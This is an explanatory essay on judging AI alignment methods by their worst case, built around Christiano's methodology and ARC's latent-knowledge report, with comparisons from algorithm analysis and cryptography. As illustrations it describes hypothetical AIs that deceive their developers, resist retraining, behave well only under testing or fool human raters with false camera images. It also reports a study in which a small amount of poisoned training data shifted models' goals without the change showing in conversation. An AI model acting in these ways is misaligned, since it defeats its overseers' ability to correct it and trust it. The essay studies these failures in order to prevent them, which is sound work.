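# Judging AI alignment methods by the worst possible world

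## What an alignment algorithm is and why it is hard to judge in advance

An alignment algorithm is a procedure for training or using an AI system that is meant to make the system do what its developers intend. The best-known example is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. Researchers have proposed many others and want to know which will still work on AI systems far more capable than today's, but nobody can test that yet.

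The worst-case standard is one way to choose among alignment algorithms. Under this standard, we reject an algorithm if it fails badly in any world where it has to work, however unlikely that world is. A "world" is one complete way the unknown facts could be, including how the trained model works inside and how it behaves on new inputs.

An everyday example is a smoke alarm that runs off the mains and has no battery. It will sound in almost every house fire, but not in one that starts in the wiring and cuts the power first. A buyer who cares about average performance would ask how often fires start that way, and might well keep the alarm. A buyer who applies the worst-case standard would return it as soon as they thought of the wiring fire, without checking how common such fires are.

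Two texts from 2021 set out the standard for AI. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021), who had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, described it as his own way of working. In December, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research organisation he founded, published a much longer report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It applies the standard to a single problem, how to get an AI to report what it knows, and uses an imaginary vault-guarding system called the SmartVault as its running example.

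Unlike the buyer of the smoke alarm, AI developers mostly can't open up a model and see how it works, because of how they train models.

### Training and generalisation

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them.

Write θ for the weights, f_θ(x) for the model's output on an input x, and y for the output that the developers want. The training loss is the average error over n examples:

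L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is small when the output is close to the wanted one and large when it is far off. Gradient descent lowers L in many small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. That list of slopes is the gradient, ∇L(θ). Every weight then moves a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

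θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The small number η sets the length of each step. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of the examples, so their order affects the result.

Developers choose the training data, the network's architecture and the loss, but they do not write the rule that the finished model follows. The loss depends only on the model's outputs on the training examples, so two settings of the weights that give identical outputs on those examples have equal losses, even if their outputs differ elsewhere. The random starting weights, the order of the examples and any biases in the network's design then determine which setting training reaches. A model's behaviour on inputs outside its training data is called its generalisation, and a low training loss leaves much of it undetermined.

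McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of one small added layer. On new examples similar to the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while random guessing would score 50%. A likely cause is a shortcut that works well enough on the training data, answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. Some copies relied on it completely and others less so, and nobody could have told them apart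 by their ordinary test scores. On five of the six broad categories in the harder test, though, the copies behaved fairly consistently.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, produced image recognition models that performed very differently on corrupted images. More data and bigger models did not remove the effect.

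The effect also carries over from one stage of training to the next. Developers usually train a model first on a large body of general data (pretraining) and then on a smaller set for a particular purpose (fine-tuning). In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, varying only the seed. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the test mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the mixed cases ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

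The usual measurements did little to predict which models would generalise, which is a problem for anyone trying to judge a method in advance. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 that generalised best, about what a random draw would give. Models that never generalised fitted the fine-tuning task as well as those that did. A simple probe of the models' internal workings did better. The tenth of models it ranked highest included seven of the 15, but Yang and Park still call this far from reliable. These are tiny models in an artificial world, so the particular numbers don't transfer to commercial systems.

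Misreading a sentence or an angle is a failure of skill. In alignment, the worry is a model that has the skill but uses it for the wrong end, and training data can also fail to determine which end a model pursues. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a model decides which of five ships to send on a trading run. One group of models first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, while another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then trained on the same 8,192 examples, which fit either motive because the charter and the profit motive always pick the same ship. When the researchers tested the models on choices where the two motives disagree, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second group chose profit 92% of the time.

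The developers chose this reading, but when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the charter group's rate fell from 90% to 13%. In ordinary conversation, the altered model seemed much like the unaltered one. It showed about as much knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often, so a developer who judged the two by talking to them would have missed the change.

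### Egregious misalignment

The worst-case standard aims to exclude a narrower and much worse failure than those in these experiments, where none of the models was plotting anything. Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. An AI that understands a medical study, lies about it to get a result it is after, and works to stop anyone from retraining it is egregiously misaligned, whereas giving bad medical advice because it misunderstood the study would be an ordinary mistake.

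Christiano keeps the goal narrow on purpose, since it would be unreasonable to demand an AI that never errs in any possible world. He hopes that deception and resistance are so far from what developers want that careful design could rule them out whatever the other facts turn out to be. In the discussion below his post, he compared the case to opening a compressed file and finding that the computer has begun recording every keystroke and sending the record to a stranger. Good code should make that impossible regardless of how the mathematics of compression works out.

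One commenter found this way of talking bizarre, because he thought egregious misalignment was the default result of optimising hard for almost any goal. Christiano granted that it may be the default "in some sense" if nobody takes countermeasures, much as insecure software is, but he did not accept that this makes it the likely result of a real attempt to build useful AI. Both thought AI has to be designed to avoid this failure, but they disagreed about how hard that will be.

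In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure allows for the chance that things go well. If he knew that alignment had failed as completely as it could, he would put the loss close to 100%.

Testing is a weak guard against strategic deception. A deceptive AI has reason to behave well while its developers are watching, so it may produce the same record in training as an honest one. In the ARC report, Christiano and colleagues describe two versions of a question-answering model, one that reports what it knows and one that reports what a human observer would believe. If the human makes no errors in labelling the training questions, the two have exactly the same loss. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which one gradient descent would find, but they consider the possibility of the second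 reason enough to look for a better method.

### Competitiveness

The worst-case standard also requires an alignment algorithm to be competitive. The resulting AI must cost little more, and perform little worse, than the same AI trained without the alignment method, which ARC calls the unaligned benchmark. Without this requirement, a developer could avoid egregious misalignment simply by building no powerful AI, or by building one too limited to do harm or much else. Christiano rules out a proposal if he can tell a story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or one in which it is uncompetitive.

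A safe method protects people only if developers use it, and those who skip it save money. Christiano and colleagues worry that AI systems that choose plans no human can understand could turn out to be very effective. Someone would then have a strong incentive to build them and might deploy them despite the risk. Laws or agreements between developers could require everyone to use the safer method, but these are harder to reach and enforce the more expensive the method is.

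The ARC report allows for a small amount more computation than the benchmark needs, but gives no threshold. In his own post, Christiano says it matters a great deal whether an aligned system is 1.01 or 101 times as expensive. On a $1 billion training run, the first figure adds $10 million and the second adds $100 billion. He concedes that theoretical work alone won't settle which it is. Somebody has to measure the overhead and how it grows with the size of the model.

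The requirement rules out some attractive ideas, such as having trustworthy AI assistants explain to people everything that a powerful model has worked out. Christiano and colleagues compare a hypothetical successor to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The explaining model could easily cost far more to train. If it did, developers who insisted on explanations would fall behind those who only needed predictions.

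Working researchers make a milder version of the same two demands. In a 2026 study of whether AI can automate alignment research, Anthropic describes the usual routine as proposing a fix, running the experiment, and checking that the fix carries over to new kinds of input "without eroding general capability". That routine suits failures a benchmark can score. The study lists eliciting a model's latent knowledge, a problem ARC posed in 2021, among the tasks that remain hard to supervise.

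### The builder and the breaker

ARC applies the standard through a game with two roles, which one researcher can play alone. The builder proposes an alignment algorithm. The breaker describes a world in which it might go wrong, and the builder says what the model ought to learn in that world. The breaker then describes a bad model that the same training could produce instead. Christiano calls this account a failure story. It doesn't have to be likely, but it has to be detailed enough for others to check it for contradictions. Against training on human feedback, for instance, the breaker could describe an AI that understands the world better than its human raters do and finds a plan to feed their cameras pleasant but false images. The builder may press for details and try to show that the story is incoherent or conflicts with known facts. If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to find another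 story. Otherwise, the builder has to find another algorithm.

Supporters like the game as a way to find methods that will survive surprises. Christiano and colleagues fear that an approach that works on AI of roughly human ability could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent a replacement. The game is also fast, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail usually takes less work than finding out how it behaves in practice. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that the approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". Players could reject a method that would work on every AI anyone ever builds because they can describe a hypothetical one on which it fails.

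Critics doubt that any method could succeed, and told Christiano that every algorithm will surely be egregiously misaligned under some conditions. He named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns about his own approach. In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody can produce a plausible failure story, and he thought those odds were good enough to gamble on.

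## The standard stated exactly

Whether Christiano's odds are any good depends on what exactly an algorithm has to do to pass. Let W be the set of admissible worlds, the ones in which an algorithm has to work. For an algorithm A and a world w, let L(A, w) measure how badly things go if developers use A and w turns out to be the real world. (The training loss L(θ) is a different quantity, and can be tiny when L(A, w) is enormous.) Let τ be the level at which a bad result counts as egregious misalignment. Then:

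A passes the worst-case standard if L(A, w) < τ for every w in W.

This condition ignores how probable each world is, so a single w in W with L(A, w) ≥ τ is enough to reject A. Competitiveness adds a second condition of the same form, with a limit on the cost of A in place of τ.

One commenter on *My research methodology* restated Christiano's goal in the same terms: there exists a proposal such that, for all plausible worlds, the proposal is safe in that world. Reversing the order of "there exists" and "for all" gives a much weaker claim, that for every world there is an algorithm that works in it. The weaker claim is not much use to developers, because they have to choose an algorithm before they know which world they are in. Suppose one algorithm works only if models learn to think in human concepts, and another works only if they don't. Some algorithm then works in each world, but neither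 algorithm meets Christiano's standard because neither works in both.

The commenter also described a general procedure that the builder and breaker are in effect following. You start with any algorithm and an empty list of worlds. You look for a world where the algorithm fails, add it to the list, and then look for a new algorithm that works in every world on the list. You repeat this until no world breaks the current algorithm. The list stays short enough to check item by item, so nobody has to search over all algorithms and all worlds at once. Researchers in programming languages use this procedure to generate code automatically.

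If no algorithm passes, each one fails in some world, but that world may differ from one algorithm to the next. Christiano hopes he would then find a single "hard case", a simple situation in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable whatever the developers do. He counts this as a second kind of victory, since it could show what makes alignment difficult and what any working method would have to assume.

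### Average-case and quantile standards

The average-case standard weights each world by its probability p(w):

A passes the average-case standard if Σ p(w) L(A, w) < τ.

A quantile standard requires an acceptable result with at least some chosen probability q:

A passes the quantile standard if the probability that L(A, w) < τ is at least q.

Software engineers often work to quantile standards, for instance by promising that a website will answer 99% of requests within a fifth of a second.

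The three standards can disagree about the same algorithm. The invented examples below set τ at 50 and q at 95%.

| Algorithm | Usual loss | Loss when it fails | Chance of failure | Average loss | Average-case | 95% quantile | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare failure | 2 | 100 | 1% | 2.98 | passes | passes | fails |
| Frequent failure | 2 | 100 | 10% | 11.8 | passes | fails | fails |
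| Rare catastrophe | 2 | 10,000 | 1% | 101.98 | fails | passes | fails |
| Steady mediocrity | 40 | none | 0% | 40 | passes | passes | passes |

The "rare failure" algorithm fails only in one world, which has a probability of 1%. It easily passes the quantile test because it works with probability 99%, and its average loss is tiny. It fails the worst-case standard because of that one world. The "rare catastrophe" algorithm fails just as often but a hundred times as badly. This raises its average loss but doesn't change its result on the quantile test, which depends only on how often the loss exceeds the threshold.

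"Steady mediocrity" is the only one that passes all three. Any algorithm that passes in the worst case also passes on average. If L(A, w) is below τ in every world, then the average Σ p(w) L(A, w) is below Σ p(w) τ, which equals τ because the probabilities add up to 1. But an algorithm can pass on average and still fail in the worst case, as "rare failure" does.

The proof assumes that W contains every world with nonzero probability. Suppose instead that there is a 0.1% chance that the real world lies outside W, where the loss is 100,000. Those worlds alone add 100 to the average loss, twice the limit, even if the algorithm works perfectly throughout W. The proof also doesn't show that "steady mediocrity" is the better choice. The average loss of "steady mediocrity" is more than 13 times that of "rare failure", so someone who trusted the probabilities and cared only about the average would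 choose "rare failure".

### The best worst case and an acceptable one

Passing the worst-case standard is different from having the best worst case. The minimax rule is to choose the algorithm whose largest possible loss is smallest. A finite list of options always contains such an algorithm, and finding it can be trivial.

When someone predicts 20 coin tosses in advance, one possible sequence makes every guess wrong, whatever the guesses are. All lists of guesses therefore have the same worst case, so any list, even "heads" 20 times, satisfies the minimax rule. But if an acceptable result means getting at least five tosses right, no list is acceptable in the worst case, even though every list gets ten right on average.

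The minimax rule is easy to follow when every option has the same worst-case loss, because any choice satisfies it. It also needs less information than averaging does, since each option's score depends only on its worst world and doesn't require probabilities for the worlds. The worst-case standard is harder to meet because it fixes the threshold τ in advance, and there may be no option whose worst-case loss falls below it. One response is to measure regret (the loss beyond that of the best option in the same world) instead of loss.

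Christiano responds by asking only for the absence of egregious misalignment, and he doesn't think every engineering goal could be met in the worst case. In the discussion below *My research methodology*, he wrote that if someone asked whether it should be possible to design a bridge that stands up even in the worst case, his gut reaction would be "why would that be possible?" His intuition that egregious misalignment is avoidable is a reason to look for an algorithm that passes, but it is far from proof that one exists.

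### Which worlds are in W

The larger W is, the more demanding the standard. On the broadest reading, W contains every world consistent with the training data. No algorithm that controls a model only through training examples can then meet the standard, because whatever the proposal, the breaker can point to a mathematical function that fits all the examples perfectly and does the worst possible thing on every other input.

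A narrower reading keeps only the worlds consistent with everything we know, including physics, mathematics and what researchers have learned about neural networks, as well as the training data. The builder can now answer that gradient descent would never find the function in question, or that no network of that size could compute it.

Christiano works with the narrower reading. In *My research methodology* he accepts a failure story if he sees nothing in it that contradicts what he knows about the real world. He dismisses stories that depend on the model being too weak to understand roughly what humans want, because nobody needs to solve alignment for such a model.

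ARC's wording is more permissive. Christiano and colleagues consider a model that makes its predictions with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which ones depend on which. They expect any real model to be much messier. They keep the example because it "isn't logically inconsistent or physically impossible", and say an algorithm must not fail on such a model, however unlikely it is. Taken literally, this standard would also allow worlds that contradict well-established experimental findings about neural networks, since those findings are neither laws of physics nor truths of logic. Christiano and colleagues also give a second reason for considering the example, which is that a realistic model would probably use something similar to a Bayes net for part of its reasoning.

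One of Christiano's examples shows how a world can drop out of W. *My research methodology* discusses imitative generalisation, a proposal to search for a model of the world that humans can understand and use to predict the same data as the AI. He imagined an AI that predicts its data by simulating the world atom by atom, and reads the answers off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores them. To make the same predictions, a human would need all the facts about the atoms, but would not need to know how the atoms relate to anything people care about, such as whether someone has hacked a camera. Adding that information complicates the model without improving its predictions, so the search leaves it out.

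Then he noticed that the story was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of physics that includes itself. But the algorithm had the same problem when he replaced the atoms with a coarser model that was still unlike the way humans think. He concluded that this revised story could probably happen, and went back to trying to improve the algorithm.

Researchers can also make W smaller on purpose, by adding an explicit assumption about the world and throwing out the stories that violate it.

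### How detailed a failure story has to be

Nobody can describe a world completely. A failure story leaves out almost everything, so it describes a large set of worlds. It is a counterexample if at least one of those worlds is in W and has a loss of τ or more. Christiano similarly calls a story plausible if there is some plausible way to fill in all the details. He treats stories as plausible until someone shows otherwise, which he calls "a pretty low bar".

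A commenter summarising the post for a newsletter thought the bar for a counterexample might be too low to be useful. He gave a story that seems to fit any algorithm. The designers fail to consider some circumstance C, and the model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in C. Then C happens. This story appears consistent with everything we know, and if it counts as a counterexample, no algorithm can pass.

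Christiano replied that he starts from roughly that story, then asks what the rule of thumb is and why C leads the model to kill people. He usually begins by saying what kind of model the training produced. Next he looks for a different model that would do better in training or be easier to learn, because finding one would undermine the claim that training produced the bad one. If he can't find one, he adds detail to the story and tries again.

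He can't specify all billion parameters, so after a limited number of rounds he has to decide that the story is plausible enough, which he admits takes discretion. The commenter accepted the explanation but said he still couldn't apply the method because he didn't share the intuitions behind it. This is a weakness in the standard as a public test, because two competent people could agree on the formula and on every known fact and still disagree about whether an algorithm has failed.

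### No counterexample, or none found

Under the formula at the start of this discussion, A passes if W contains no counterexample, whether or not anyone looks for one. ARC's stated goal instead depends on a search, because Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy for which they can't think of any counterexamples "despite trying hard". Christiano's 25–50% estimate also applies to this search-relative standard, since it covers any strategy that *looks* as if it works.

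An algorithm can pass the search-relative test and later fail it when somebody thinks of a counterexample. How much a failed search should reassure us depends on how good the searchers are. Suppose that, before the search, there is a 50% chance that a counterexample exists. If the searchers would find an existing one 80% of the time but find nothing, the chance that one exists falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. If they would find it 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%.

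It is hard to know which of these is closer to the truth, but Christiano's own experience suggests that searches can be slow. He spent years on iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of a more capable AI. In the comments on *My research methodology*, the researcher Rohin Shah recalled an objection from around 2016 that the method would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Shah thought Christiano's later failure story for iterated amplification was mostly a clearer and more general version of this objection. Christiano replied that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how the method might fail, but until mid-2017 he thought something like it could work without too many big changes. By early 2018, a year or more after the early objection, he had decided that it needed fundamental new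 ingredients.

Another commenter pointed out the difference between "there is no plausible failure" and "we can't think of one". Christiano answered that the difference won't matter until researchers have an algorithm they can't break, which he thought was a long way off. They would then switch to explaining why no failure story is possible, and a good explanation might be a strong argument for safety. He doesn't expect a proof. He writes in *My research methodology* that at best there will be convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story".

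He would also want extensive testing before anyone used the algorithm where a failure could be catastrophic. One test he suggests is to change the training procedure in ways that seem as harmful as possible, while keeping every condition the safety argument relies on, and see whether the model still behaves well. This would test the theory directly, because an argument that covers the worst case should also cover training that someone has deliberately made worse.

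### Five levels of caution

A commenter on *My research methodology* tried to compare Christiano's standard with rival standards by asking what would make researchers satisfied with an alignment scheme.

| Level | Researchers are satisfied when |
|---|---|
| 1. Naive alignment | they can tell a story about how the scheme works |
| 2. Typical-case alignment | they have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
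| 3. Worst-case alignment | they have tried hard and can't think of any plausible failure |
| 4. Ordinary paranoia | they have tried hard and can't think of any logically and physically possible failure |
| 5. Security mindset | they have also written out an argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

The commenter expected many AI labs to stop at level 1 and the better ones, those with large and respected safety teams, to reach level 2. The commenter put Christiano at level 3 and thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment research group, was asking for level 5.

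In terms of the formulas, level 1 requires only one world in which the scheme works. Level 2 is close to a quantile test with q near one half. Levels 3 and 4 are search-relative versions of the worst-case standard and differ only in the size of W. Level 5 comes nearest to the absolute version because it requires a positive reason to think that no counterexample exists.

Christiano replied that he doesn't see levels 3 and 4 as very different, because plausibility is a spectrum and he sees no need to draw a firm line on it. As the work continues, the most plausible remaining failure should become less and less plausible, until it obviously won't happen. He described level 5 as a later stopping point in the same process, and expected researchers to rely more on experiments and less on theory as they approached it.

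The 2021 texts partly support him, since his own post uses the language of level 3 and the ARC report, a few months later, uses that of level 4. But the distinction matters when deciding whether a particular algorithm has failed. The commenter observed that a strict enough test of plausibility turns the worst-case standard into the typical-case one. Suppose researchers remove the least likely worlds from W until the rest have a total probability of 95%. Any algorithm that works in all the remaining worlds also passes the 95% quantile test, and the breaker can no longer appeal to an unlikely world, as the standard was meant to allow.

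### Worst worlds, worst inputs and worst outcomes

Research on adversarial robustness uses the phrase "worst case" differently. It starts with a trained model and looks for the input on which the model does worst. An attacker might change a few pixels in a photograph of a panda so that an image classifier labels it a gibbon. The weights θ stay fixed, and the attacker searches for the x that makes the loss ℓ(f_θ(x), y) as large as possible. Under the worst-case standard for alignment, the world varies, including which model the training produces.

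A classifier that mistakes an altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon is not robust, but it isn't deceiving anyone. A model could also correctly classify every altered photograph its developers try and still be egregiously misaligned, if it behaves well only because it is being tested. Robustness and alignment do overlap, because a world specifies how the model behaves on every input. A world in which the model receives one unusual message and then acts against its developers is therefore a counterexample.

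Tobias Baumann, who works on reducing the risk of extreme future suffering, uses "worst-case AI safety" for a third kind of work, which aims to prevent the very worst outcomes of advanced AI, such as suffering on an enormous scale. That amounts to setting τ far higher, so that only the most terrible results count as failures. A researcher who shares Baumann's priorities could still choose between projects entirely by how much each one lowers the chance of such an outcome. Someone applying Christiano's standard, however, would reject an algorithm over a much less terrible failure that will almost certainly never happen.

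## Worst-case analysis in computer science and how far the comparison holds

Christiano took the worst-case standard from theoretical computer science, where researchers have judged algorithms by their performance on the worst inputs for more than half a century. They have learned a lot about when this standard works and when it is misleading, and some of this applies to alignment.

### Worst-case running time

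Quicksort is a common way to sort a list. In its simplest version, the computer takes the first item, called the pivot, and compares every other item with it. Smaller items go to the left of the pivot and larger ones to the right. The computer then repeats this with each part until no part has more than one item.

If the list is in random order, the pivot usually leaves a fair share of the items on each side, and the number of comparisons grows roughly as n log n for a list of n items. If the list is already sorted, the first item is always the smallest. Nothing goes to its left, so each round deals with the pivot and nothing else, and the total is

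(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

or about n²/2. For a million items, that means 500 billion comparisons instead of about 25 million. A computer that makes a billion comparisons a second would need more than eight minutes instead of a fortieth of a second.

An algorithm's worst-case running time for inputs of size n is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of that size. Its average-case running time is the expected number of steps when the input comes from a chosen probability distribution. Worst-case running time has the same form as the worst-case standard for alignment, with inputs in place of worlds and running time in place of harm.

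Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, points out that for almost any two algorithms, each outperforms the other on some inputs. To rank them, we need to summarize each one's performance as a single number. The table gives the approximate number of comparisons needed to sort a million items. Insertion sort places each item in turn among those already sorted, and merge sort repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones.

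| Algorithm | List already sorted | Random order | Worst input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 1 million | 250 billion | 500 billion |
| Quicksort, first item as pivot | 500 billion | 25 million | 500 billion |
| Merge sort | 10 million | 19 million | 19 million |

Worst-case analysis looks only at the last column and picks merge sort.

Theorists like worst-case bounds partly because they hold without any model of the inputs. Someone who writes the sorting routine for a programming language can't know what other people will sort with it. Many real lists are nearly sorted rather than in random order, such as yesterday's customer list with a few new names at the end. In *Distributional Analysis* (2020), another chapter of the same book, Roughgarden warns that averaging can lead researchers to fit an algorithm too closely to the distribution they assumed.

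We can also add worst-case bounds together. If a program sorts 1,000 lists of a million items each, merge sort will never need more than 19 billion comparisons, whatever the rest of the program did to the lists beforehand. For quicksort, we can't multiply the average of 25 million comparisons per list by 1,000, because an earlier step might produce a sorted list every time. The same problem could arise in alignment schemes that use one AI to help train the next, because a mistake that is rare on ordinary inputs may be common on the inputs another AI produces.

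### Assuming that someone reads everything

Cryptographers start from a deliberately pessimistic threat model, a statement of what an attacker can see and do. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes a cryptographer who wants two people to be able to communicate privately even if an eavesdropper reads every message between them. The cryptographer admits that usually nobody is spying, but finds the assumption simple and convenient. A method that works under it will also work in easier conditions. If no method works, the cryptographer learns that people have to keep eavesdroppers away from the messages some other way.

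A threat model still doesn't define what counts as a successful attack. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says that early modern cryptographers worked informally at this stage. They would "tell a story about how someone learns something about your secret", and only gradually developed precise definitions.

One such story involves public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a matching private key can decrypt it. Suppose a hospital encrypts the word "positive" or "negative" and sends it to a patient's doctor. If the scheme always encrypts a word the same way, an eavesdropper can encrypt both words with the published key and see which result matches the hospital's message. She then knows the test result without having found the private key. In other stories she learns only part of a message, such as whether a number in it is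 even. A cryptographer who fixed these leaks one at a time could never be sure that they had found them all.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali replaced the list of stories with a definition. The scheme in Goldwasser and Micali (1982), *Probabilistic encryption & how to play mental poker*, has to keep all information about the message from an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and has the ciphertext. Their journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), develops the idea now known as semantic security. Let m be the message, f(m) any fact about it, and p the chance of guessing f(m) correctly without seeing the ciphertext, using the best possible guess. The scheme is semantically secure if

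Pr[attacker outputs f(m)] < p + 1/kᶜ

for every efficient attacker, every fact f, every probability distribution of messages and every constant c, once the key length k is large enough. "Efficient" means that the attacker's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. If 90% of the hospital's results are negative, someone who always guesses "negative" is right 90% of the time. An eavesdropper who reads the ciphertext must not be able to do noticeably better.

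Goldwasser and Micali met this definition by adding randomness to encryption. The recipient multiplies two large primes together and publishes the product N, along with a suitable number Y. To send a 0, the sender picks a random number r and sends the remainder of r² after division by N. To send a 1, the sender does the same with Yr². With the toy values N = 7 × 11 = 77 and Y = 76, choosing r = 2 gives 4 for a 0 and 73 for a 1, while r = 3 gives 9 and 68. The recipient decrypts these by dividing by 7. Square numbers can only leave remainders of 0, 1, 2 or 4, so 73 and 68, which leave 3 and 5, must be 1s, while 4 and 9, which leave 4 and 2, are 0s. As far as anyone knows, an eavesdropper who can't factor N has no efficient way to tell encrypted 0s from encrypted 1s. The hospital trick also fails, because encrypting the same word twice almost always gives different results.

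The first scheme is inefficient because it typically turns each bit of the message into about 1,024 bits of ciphertext. *An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information* (Blum and Goldwasser, 1985) then combined this kind of secrecy with efficiency. Christiano hopes for something similar in alignment, where an algorithm has to be competitive as well as safe.

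Cryptography's standard is weaker than the ARC report's, though. It allows a tiny chance that the attacker guesses the private key by luck, and Goldwasser and Micali claim only that extracting information is "hard on the average". They take the worst case over attackers and kinds of message, but not over the sender's and recipient's own random choices. Read literally, the worst-case standard for alignment rejects an algorithm if it fails on even one unlucky random seed in training.

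The definition also leaves out attackers with unlimited computing power. Keeping a message secret from them requires a key as long as the message itself, which is impractical for most uses. In effect, cryptographers limited the set of admissible worlds so that some scheme could pass, while keeping it large enough to be useful.

### The simplex method

In other parts of computer science, worst-case analysis has sometimes led to bad advice. The best-known case is linear programming, which means making a weighted sum as large as possible while keeping other weighted sums within limits. A baker might want the most profitable mix of loaves for a given amount of flour and oven time. The possible mixes form a shape with flat sides, and one of its corners is a best choice. George Dantzig's simplex method, from the 1940s, moves from corner to corner, improving the total each time, until no neighbouring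 corner is better.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty found linear programs on which this walk is absurdly long. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, discuss a version with d variables, in which the goal is to make the last one, x_d, as large as possible:

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, and εxⱼ₋₁ ≤ xⱼ ≤ 1 − εxⱼ₋₁ for every j from 2 to d

With two variables and ε = 1/4, there are four corners. The walk starts at (0, 0), one move from the best corner, (0, 1). But if the rule for choosing moves is to try the lowest-numbered variable first, the walk goes to (1, 1/4), then (1, 3/4), and then (0, 1). Each extra variable doubles the number of corners, and the walk still visits all of them. With 50 variables, the best corner is still one move from the start, but the walk takes about 1.1 quadrillion moves to reach it, or 36 years at a million moves a second.

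In practice, however, the number of moves the simplex method makes grows only roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, according to *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025). A rival known by 1979, the ellipsoid method, has a provably reasonable running time on every linear program. Someone who chose between the two by their worst cases would have picked the ellipsoid method, even though it can't compete with the simplex method in practice.

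Averaging over random linear programs doesn't explain the simplex method's success very well either, because real linear programs don't look random. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a compromise. An adversary chooses the worst input x, and then chance adds a little noise g, whose size depends on a number σ:

smoothed running time = the largest value, over all x of size n, of E[C_A(x + σ‖x‖g)]

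Here ‖x‖ measures how large the numbers in x are. As σ shrinks to zero, smoothed analysis becomes worst-case analysis. When σ is large, the noise swamps the input, and the result is something like average-case analysis. According to a short survey also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, the name comes from picturing running time as a graph with peaks, where blurring the graph flattens narrow peaks but not broad ones.

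Spielman and Teng proved that the smoothed running time of a version of the simplex method is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and of 1/σ. This is usually taken to mean that the inputs that make the method slow are isolated, and that real data contains enough noise to avoid them. Their original bound, which grows as n⁸⁶d⁵⁵σ⁻³⁰ for n constraints and d variables, was far too large to predict running times in practice. With 100 constraints, the first factor alone is 10¹⁷². Bach and Huiberts have since reduced the bound to about σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4).

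Bach and colleagues doubt that smoothed analysis explains the simplex method's speed. In most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are nonzero, but the noise in smoothed analysis makes all of them nonzero. If noise is added only to the nonzero entries of the Klee–Minty example, the method can still take the long walk. Real inputs also may not have the kind of noise that smoothed analysis assumes. In one real problem, random changes of 0.1% to the untidy-looking numbers in a constraint made the original solution miss the required value by 150% on average. Software manuals also recommend entering numbers as precisely as possible, whereas smoothed analysis gives better guarantees when there is more noise.

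As an alternative, Bach and colleagues read the manuals and source code of simplex software and interviewed its developers. They then proved that the simplex method is fast under assumptions based on what they found, such as the small tolerances the software allows when checking constraints.

A smoothed standard for alignment would reject an algorithm only if it still failed after small random changes to the world. But researchers would first have to say what counts as a small change to a trained model's reasoning. Bach and colleagues' criticism suggests that researchers shouldn't choose whichever definition makes the mathematics easiest.

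### Predicting, ranking and inventing

Roughgarden separates three uses of worst-case analysis and grades it differently on each. It predicts performance accurately only for algorithms, such as merge sort, that do about equally well on all inputs of a given size. It gets a middling grade for ranking algorithms. He thinks it has been tremendously useful for designing new algorithms, because it has led researchers to thousands of them, many of practical value. In linear programming, for example, theorists developed interior-point methods five years after the ellipsoid method. Interior-point methods have a good worst-case guarantee and also rival the simplex method in practice.

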